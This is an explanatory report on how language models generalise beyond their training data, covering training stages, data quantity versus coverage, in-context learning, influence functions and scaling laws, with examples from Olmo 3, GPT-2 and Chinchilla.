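# How far language models generalise beyond their training, and whether data limits them

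## What do narrow training and broad competence mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting what comes next, adding the prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions fit a huge collection of documents, much of it from the web. They then train the model further on chosen tasks such as mathematics and programming. The finished model can translate, write software, summarise a contract and explain a chess position.

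Researchers use "generalisation" to mean success on material that training did not include. They disagree about how far language models generalise and whether developers will run short of training data. Both debates rely on a few technical terms, and both use "narrow" in several senses.

### How developers train a language model

Olmo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is how many it has. The effect of size is clearest in knowledge of facts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model did much better than its smaller one on knowledge tests. DeepSeek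 expected this because models with more parameters retain more of their training text.

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as an example of one token and "unbelievable" as an example of three: "un", "believ" and "able".

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. If a web page contains the line "23 × 47 = 1081", the model is trained to predict the digits of the answer in the same way as every other token on the page, with no label marking the line as arithmetic.

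The score at this stage is the loss. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. Validation loss is the same average on text that the developers kept out of training, so a model can't score well by memorising. Some people instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens.

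Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which puts the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model at roughly 10^24 operations. Ettinger and colleagues report that it took 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished 32-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and they put the cost at $2.75 million.

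A freshly pretrained model continues documents, and post-training teaches it to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts (the text a user gives the model) together with good responses for the model to imitate. An example might pair "What is 23 × 47?" with a written-out multiplication. The learning rule is the same as in pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which sets out the recipe for an earlier Olmo model, describes SFT as next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and responses.

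In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of learning to imitate text, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a very simple example. A model already trained on multiplication by next-token prediction writes four attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

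Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, was trained with SFT, then on pairs of better and worse responses, then with RL. These later stages use much less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller Olmo 3 at 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in a middle phase of more selective text, and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than 1% of the total. Post-training took a larger share of the time, about nine of the 56 days for the larger model, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

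Loss measures how well a raw pretrained model compresses text and does not depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it cannot show what the model gained in those nine days. To measure what comes after pretraining, researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter version with extra RL, scored 96.2 out of 100 on a benchmark of competition mathematics, 91.5 on one of short programming tasks, and 86.4 on one of exam questions from dozens of subjects. OLMo 2, its predecessor of the same size, had scored 49.2, 44.4 and 77.1. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the newer model scored lower, at 30.9 against 37.2.

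Broad competence means doing well on many tasks that differ in subject and form. Olmo 3 has a good deal of it, though more in some areas than others, but this doesn't show that the model generalises far beyond its training. Ettinger and colleagues chose the text for the middle phase of training to improve performance in code, mathematics and general knowledge, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The model could therefore score highly in mathematics because it was trained on a lot of relevant material, while generalising very little beyond it.

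### Narrow in objective, in domain or in reward

When people call the training of language models narrow, they may have any of three things in mind.

Training can be narrow in its objective even when its subject matter is very broad. Pretraining optimises only the probability the model assigns to the next token, with no separate objective for translation, arithmetic or law, but the training text is as varied as any collection people have assembled.

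Training can also be narrow in its domain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of general text, then only on mathematics, using SFT on 859,490 worked solutions followed by RL. Ettinger and colleagues released a similar set of 7-billion-parameter models, made by applying RL directly to the base model, with one version trained only on mathematics and another only on code. They also removed practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training text, because a gain that looks like learning may otherwise be recall.

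The third is the reward. A program can easily check some answers, such as the result of a multiplication or code that has to pass tests. It can't check in the same way whether an essay is persuasive or a letter is tactful. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a form of RL that uses only tasks with checkable answers. *OLMo-Detect* describes it as replacing a learned judge of quality with a fixed, rule-based checker. The checker is usually part of an RL environment, a setting with tasks, allowed actions and a grader. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of a Pokémon video game. The model can catch creatures, fight and trade, it earns points based on the outcome, and it can play an enormous number of times.

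Training can be narrow in its domain, in its reward, or in both. SFT on mathematics is narrow in domain but uses no reward. The RL behind Olmo 3 Think covered mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, so it was fairly broad in domain, though much of it still depended on answers that a program could check. Mathematics-only RL with a right-or-wrong grader is narrow in both respects, but it starts from a model that has already been trained on a large part of the web.

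The claim that narrow training produces broad skill is therefore at least three claims, and they are not equally surprising. It is less surprising than it sounds that a model learns some law from predicting text, because a lot of the text is about law. It would be much more surprising if practising algebra made the same model better at law, and evidence that models learn law from text does not show that this happens.

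### What a chess engine lacks

Leela, a modern chess network, plays at close to superhuman strength even without searching ahead. It has 240 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. Its input is always the 64 squares of a board. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes its output as a set of probabilities over the legal moves and over winning, drawing and losing. Leela cannot explain why a move is good, and making it produce sentences would require changing both its architecture and its training objective.

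General-purpose language models are the reverse case. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated the playing strength of two from 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Under the usual rating formula, Gemini-3.1-Pro would score about 5 out of 100 against that grandmaster. It would still beat most people who play, and the same parameters also write code and answer questions about chemistry. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains the gap in strength by noting that these models weren't built to specialise in a game.

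Chess engines generalise within chess. Most positions in the middle of a game have never been reached before, and a good engine handles them well. But a network trained on chess does badly at Go, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out, even though the learning method behind AlphaZero, an earlier game-playing system, can master either game when trained on it. In AlphaZero, which people sometimes offer as an example of general AI, the learning method is general but each trained network is narrow. By contrast, a single trained language model is broadly competent.

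Part of that breadth comes from the format. A language model can attempt any task that can be put into words, whereas Leela cannot take a question about chemistry as input. The format does not explain why the attempts succeed. The contrast with chess engines can also make language models look more general than they are. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng ranks language models well above systems built to predict house prices or play one game, but far below people, who generalise more widely after reading much less text.

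### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data", like "narrow", is ambiguous. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage in its essay on whether data will hold back very rapid AI progress. The distinction is useful whether or not the essay's argument is right.

A shortage of quantity means having too little data of a kind the model already trains on. For example, a developer has this problem if they have used every existing encyclopedia article and their model would still improve with more.

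Improving data quality means providing better demonstrations of a skill that the data already shows. The web has plenty of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, but many are wrong or skip steps. Careful step-by-step solutions by experts would teach the same skill to a higher standard. Removing the worst existing solutions would also help, to a degree.

When the problem is coverage, the data does not show the skill at all. Forethought gives the example of building a financial model in a spreadsheet. A company may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one, and thousands more finished spreadsheets would not help much. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue writes that the areas where current systems do badly are nearly always ones where the web has little relevant data, or where the data is private or does not exist. This suggests that such gaps are common,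 but it is one practitioner's impression and is not backed by a count.

Data quality and coverage are hard to separate in practice. Beren (2025) says in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that what developers call high-quality data is often data that matches the tasks they care about. A developer who adds a large set of programming exercises and reports an improvement in quality may therefore have added missing coverage. The distinction matters because better demonstrations should improve skills the model already had, while new coverage should produce skills it lacked.

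How much a gap in the training data hurts a model's performance depends on how well the model generalises. Suppose a developer wants a model to handle 10,000 different office tasks, and the model needs 1,000 examples to learn any one of them in isolation. If nothing carries over between tasks, the developer must collect a separate set of examples for each task, or 10 million in total. If learning one task also teaches the model 99 related tasks, 100 well-chosen tasks and 100,000 examples are enough. These numbers are invented, and real transfer is partial and uneven, but the same amount of data can be ample under one assumption and far too small under the other.

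Ng describes a process closer to training each skill separately. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, researchers find or generate a lot of relevant data and clean it. To teach it to use a web browser, they may build many practice environments for a narrow set of tasks. Forethought links two weaknesses, needing many examples per skill and failing to transfer skills, because either makes a model weak where data is scarce. AI research is one such area, with abundant code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good judgement about which experiments are worth running. Unless practice at coding also improves that judgement, someone will have to record researchers at work or build practice tasks for each part of the job.

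## Why does predicting text teach so many tasks?

Pretraining spares developers most of the work of collecting examples one task at a time. People who write for the web often translate, summarise, give directions and do sums, so a model that learns to predict their text gets practice at all of these. Researchers at OpenAI made this argument in 2019, when there was little evidence for it. Later experiments support much of it, but they also show that a model's performance can depend heavily on a small share of the documents.

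### One objective, many tasks

For a text of N tokens, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a model with parameters θ, the average loss that pretraining minimises is:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1 to N.

Nothing in the formula mentions a task.

Suppose a web page contains the line "The cat is asleep, or in French: Le chat dort", and count each French word as one token. A model that has learned some French, but not how French corresponds to English, can predict that a French sentence is coming. It might assign "Le" a probability of 0.2, "chat" 0.001 and "dort" 0.01. The losses on the three words are 1.6, 6.9 and 4.6, an average of 4.4. A model that can translate might assign the same words 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, for an average loss of 0.44. The probabilities are invented, but they show how translating lowers the loss on a line like this.

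Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found many such lines in the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In one, a man who hates the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" argues that a system built for one task learns p(output | input), but a general system needs p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might call for a translation, a summary or a reply. In ordinary writing, words such as "in French:" indicate the task, so a translation exercise can be treated as a string of text. Supervised training would score the model only on the French part of that string, while next-token prediction scores it on every part. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore predict the French as well as possible. In effect, a varied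 collection of text is a mixture of training sets for many tasks, unlabelled and in very unequal amounts.

The argument describes an ideal predictor, and real training produces something well short of one. Radford and colleagues reported that in preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly from predicting text than from explicit supervision. Even an ideal predictor would predict what people write, so if most writers get a certain sum wrong, the objective favours the wrong answer.

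Researchers can easily test the translation example by removing translations from the training text. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. They then repeated the training without the documents that mixed two languages, about 2% of the text. The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Restoring only the documents that set a text beside its translation, roughly 0.3% of all the text, brought the score back to 20.2. Restoring only the documents that switch between languages without translating, which were five times as common, raised it to just 12.4.

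Without the parallel documents, a model that should have produced German left most of the sentences in English. But its scores on commonsense and reasoning tests in each language barely changed. The models still represented whole sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, and the loss was mostly in matching individual words. So the demonstrations in the parallel documents account for most of the translation skill, but some of the connection between languages forms without them.

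These models had only 1.35 billion parameters, and the four languages are closely related. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes a similar effect when an existing model was trained further on Southeast Asian languages. Replacing parallel sentences with ordinary text in the same languages cut the score for translation into English from 38.0 to 23.2. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) counted more than 30 million translation pairs in the training text of PaLM, a large Google model, though nobody had put them there to teach translation. Such pairs explain part of the translation ability of smaller models, so a skill that seems untaught may have had millions of examples.

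A model also has to keep seeing the examples. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received all its parallel text at the start of training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once that text ran out.

### From GPT-2 to instruction tuning

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To get a summary from it, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article, because people online often write that before a short version. The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap, against 15.0 without the hint. The model was doing the task, but badly, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. GPT-2 also scored 11.5 BLEU translating French into English, although the team had tried to remove foreign-language pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

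The "TL;DR:" trick still works in a newer form. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 38% of a set of mathematics problems unaided and about 70% when the word "Okay" appeared in the first or second paragraph of its answer. Inserting the word later did not help. Although "Okay" contains no advice about mathematics, it shifted the model's internal states towards those produced by worked reasoning from the middle phase of training, and the shift lasted only when the word came early. The researchers could also give an arbitrary phrase a comparable effect by editing the training data. Some apparent instructions to a model are therefore closer to selecting which part of its training text it should continue. In this case, developers had deliberately included the worked reasoning in the training data, which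 weakens the case for crediting such skills to web text in general.

OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made it common to put worked examples in the prompt. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and a request with no examples zero-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

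Users mostly prefer to say what they want without writing examples. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as requests. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) designed a fairly strict test of whether it helps with kinds of request left out of the tuning. They took a 137-billion-parameter Google model and 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. They then tuned several versions of the model, each time leaving out the whole cluster they meant to test. For example, to test whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they tuned it without any datasets of that type. They also left out paraphrasing datasets, because those are too similar.

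The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. This result uses the best instruction template for each dataset where the team had spare data to choose one. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose as the team increased the number of tuning clusters from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off, although sentiment analysis added little. Versions tuned on the same tasks without written instructions did much worse. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar experiment that produced T0, a model that often outperformed others many times its size.

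Wei and colleagues held the test tasks out of FLAN's instruction tuning, but not out of its 2.49 trillion tokens of pretraining, which must have contained many examples of people drawing inferences and answering questions. Tuning also helped on only three of seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing. Both points suggest that FLAN mainly learned to connect instructions with tasks it could already partly do. This is still generalisation, since it extended to types of task outside the tuning set, but it is better evidence that instruction-following generalises than that the underlying skills do.

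The effect of tuning also depended on model size. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at the held-out tasks, perhaps because learning the tuning tasks used up their capacity.

### Learning a task from the prompt

In few-shot prompting, a model works out a task from examples in the prompt and performs it without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, a user can list six customer complaints, each followed by a code from the user's own filing system, and the model will often give a seventh complaint the right code, even though it was never trained on those codes.

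One plausible reason that predicting text teaches so many tasks is that text repeats itself locally. A novel may name a character on its first page and use that name for the next 300 pages, though the name appears in no other book. A model can't have memorised the name beforehand, so it predicts better if it looks back at the earlier text.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested this idea with handwritten characters from many alphabets. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by one that the model had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In some sequences, which the team called bursty, the last character had already appeared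 three times among the eight, so the model could also find its label by looking back through the sequence. The team then tested the models on new characters with newly assigned labels, which the models could find only by looking back.

Models did better on the test when more of their training sequences were bursty. They also did better when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer. Neither property was enough without the other. Models that did better on the test usually memorised less, but they kept both abilities when the character frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common character appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Words in natural languages roughly follow this law. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never beat chance at looking back, even with the same data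 and number of parameters.

So language has the statistical features that produced in-context learning in these small image models, but the experiment does not show that the same features produced it in GPT-3. In the theory Azizian and Hasan (2025) present in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, training data with many rare items helps a model identify the right task under unfamiliar conditions, but it makes generalisation worse, especially when there is little data.

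All this could be true even if the model learns nothing new from its prompt. On one influential account, in-context learning is a search for the training task that the prompt resembles, which the model then performs. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a setting where searching among training tasks and learning a new one lead to different predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y, where y = w·x plus random noise, and the model must predict y for the next x. The researchers trained transformers on a fixed number of different lists and tested them on new ones.

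A model can do this well in two ways. It can compare the examples with every list from training and average the lists, giving most weight to those that fit best. This is the best possible method for the training tasks, but it does badly on new tasks. Alternatively, the model can estimate w from the examples alone using ridge regression, a standard technique that works for any list.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved as if they were using the lists from training, and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then varied the amount of practice per task. Extra practice on the same tasks made the models more specialised and worse at new ones when the number of training tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, but better at new ones when it was above that threshold. Doubling the data could therefore help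 or hurt, depending on how many distinct tasks it contained.

The models above the threshold would also have had a lower training loss if they had relied on the training lists. So the argument about an ideal predictor explains how a model learns the tasks in its data, but not how it gets beyond them. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process steers transformers away from the more specialised solution, but they did not identify it.

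The number of tasks required only doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, while the number of possible tasks grew exponentially. A list of 32 required roughly 65,000 tasks. If language works similarly, a training set can prepare a model for new tasks without coming close to covering every possible one.

Later work on similar toy problems mostly agrees. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), models trained on tasks from only part of the task space could handle tasks from the rest once that part was wide enough. Making the models deeper did not change how wide it had to be. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a related result for tasks that had zero probability in training and confirms it on a GPT-2-type model. It also finds that diversity speeds up training, because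 a model first learns what the tasks have in common and then picks up the differences quickly. This requires the tasks to have something in common, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that no model can learn a task from its prompt if the task is wholly unrelated to its training.

Models may be able to learn tasks from prediction without human language. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model that learned six in-context tasks from sequences generated by computer programs, with no human text. Training on sequences from a fixed artificial grammar taught little beyond recalling paired items, so the structure of the data seems to matter more than whether it is language.

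Nobody has measured the threshold for a real language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks, let alone count them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still treats the relationship between model size, data diversity and in-context learning as unsettled.

### Facts, procedures and the documents behind them

For a model of normal size, researchers can instead start from an answer and ask which training documents made it more likely. The exact method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

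influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d).

Here g(d) and g(a) are the gradients for the document and the answer, which describe how small changes to the parameters would affect the loss on each. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The score is high when a parameter change that makes the document easier to predict also makes the answer more probable.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

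For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, it appeared twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Missing data doesn't explain this, because the team found results of individual steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions.

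The influential documents for mathematics questions showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's top 100 documents always included some that gave the method as a formula or as code. One was a short JavaScript function for the equation of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, whereas most factual questions were influenced by separate documents. The models seem to have learned a method from many demonstrations and applied it to new numbers. Ruis and colleagues do not claim that models always work this way, and they accept that reasoning can still depend on how often similar problems appear in training.

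The 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining data, so the mathematical answers might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. The team thinks this is unlikely for such simple sums.

There is also some doubt about whether influence functions find the text a model learned from. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining models without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact. They confirmed that the new model had failed to learn it, then checked whether the original model's influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the kind removed. For facts, at most 35% were. In a model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

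Removing the supporting sentences also lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by only about 3 points, from 20.5%. Small models apparently guess many facts from related text, so not every fact they get right comes from documents that state it. The result weakens any conclusion drawn from an answer's absence from the top 500, because the method can miss documents that matter. But these were GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. When Ruis and colleagues did their own retraining check on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the fine-tuning documents with the highest influence scores lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

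Even if the account is right, it describes generalisation mostly within one kind of problem. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also influenced answers to others, but the influence scores mostly did not carry over to linear equations or arithmetic. Code may be an exception, because it was over-represented among the influential documents for all three kinds of problem. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that some procedures are useful more widely. Models learned better from language, code and mathematics if they were first trained briefly on rule-governed sequences with no subject matter.

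## How much breadth does scale add?

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and trained on far more text. It did many more tasks well, though its training objective was the same. Researchers can predict quite precisely how much this kind of scaling lowers the loss, but it is much harder to predict which new tasks, or how many, a model will learn to do as the loss falls.

### What more parameters and more text do to the loss

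Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the final losses, now known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because even that predictor could not be sure how a sentence will end. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The formula assumes that the model is trained on each token about once, so repeated text needs a different formula.

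The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The table shows how the predicted loss changes if the developer doubles the parameters, the training tokens or both.

| | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
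|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Twice the data | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| Twice both | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.890 |

Doubling the data takes as much compute as doubling the parameters, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Here the extra data lowers the loss by 0.029 and the extra parameters by only 0.018. Each further doubling lowers the loss by less. Adding parameters alone also cannot make up for missing text, because even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85.

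The advantage of data over parameters in this example depends on constants that were probably wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, doubling either Chinchilla's data or its parameters lowers the loss by about 0.017.

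The new constants agree better with the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, which both suggested that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Using an earlier scaling law, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. As a result, most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

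The usual summary of the newer advice is 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. The larger Olmo 3 model, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, only about 0.06 above Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects, more than seven points better than Gopher. A small difference in loss can therefore matter a lot in practice.

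### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, such an ability could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. If many abilities behave like this, developers will not know in advance what a larger model will be able to do.

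Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. At p = 0.99 it is 90%. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably score zero or one, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly even though accuracy per token had risen steadily.

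When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, its improvement with scale became much smoother. They found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

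The jump still matters, because someone who needs the right total on an invoice has no use for nine correct digits out of ten. The evidence is mixed on whether developers can see the jump coming. Wei, Tay and colleagues had themselves noticed that the loss on some tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance, but this did not tell them when accuracy would rise. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. So harsh scoring explains many of the sudden jumps, but probably not all.

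### Smooth loss from many separate skills

A model could also learn each skill suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model learns discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. One piece might be continuing a numbered list. They also suppose that some quanta are useful far more often than others, and that models learn the most useful ones first.

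Suppose the k-th most useful skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly on text that requires any of the others, and the total frequency of those is roughly proportional to n^−α. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the avoidable loss is roughly proportional to N^−α, which is the form of the second term in the Chinchilla law. The loss curve is smooth because it combines thousands of sudden improvements, most of them tiny.

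With α = 0.34, the 1,000 most useful skills account for about 92% of the times a skill is needed to predict text. The next 1,000 account for 1.7%, so learning them would double a model's number of skills but barely reduce its loss. If the quanta model is right, later scaling adds breadth mainly through rare skills, and the average loss is a poor measure of how many.

The same model also predicts how much data those rare skills require. Suppose a language model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. Then the number of skills it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so doubling the data adds about 68% more skills. The loss from limited data should fall with an exponent of α/(1+α), or 0.25. That is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published but well below the re-estimated 0.37, so the agreement with the published figure is weak evidence.

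Michaud and colleagues have better evidence from an artificial case. They trained small networks on many unrelated puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. As real language models got larger, the loss dropped suddenly on only some tokens. On others it fell gradually, perhaps because predicting them draws on several skills at once.

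There is no agreed way to list or count the quanta in a language model. The simple version of the theory also leaves out transfer, because it assumes that learning one skill doesn't help a model learn another. If rare skills share parts with common ones, a model could learn the rare ones from much less text than the calculation suggests.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others, which suggests that skills are not largely separate. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 publicly available models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixes of scores that account for as much of the difference between models as possible. One mix accounted for about 80% of the variation on standard benchmarks, and three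 together accounted for about 97%.

Within a family of similarly trained models, these common factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how much compute they needed to reach a given level. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of weaker models and could then use the factors to predict how larger models would do on tasks where ability had seemed emergent.

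The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to newer models. Few models take every test, and old tests become too easy to separate the best ones. The index gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing which, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a basic version, a model with capability C should get this score on a benchmark of difficulty d:

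score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. As an invented example, if d is 140 and a is 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27% and a model at 150 should score 73%. The method finds the values of C, d and a that best fit all the known scores. It can then place a new model on the scale using its scores on whichever benchmarks it has taken.

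Developers who can afford more compute usually also buy more data and build more practice tasks for every subject that popular benchmarks test. Scores could therefore rise together even if no skill carried over to any other, so the common factor is not necessarily a kind of general intelligence that scale increases. The factor also reflects only what benchmarks measure, which is mostly fairly short tasks with clear answers.

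And it leaves out the particular strengths and weaknesses of each model, such as Olmo 3.1 Think's strong mathematics and weak recall of facts.

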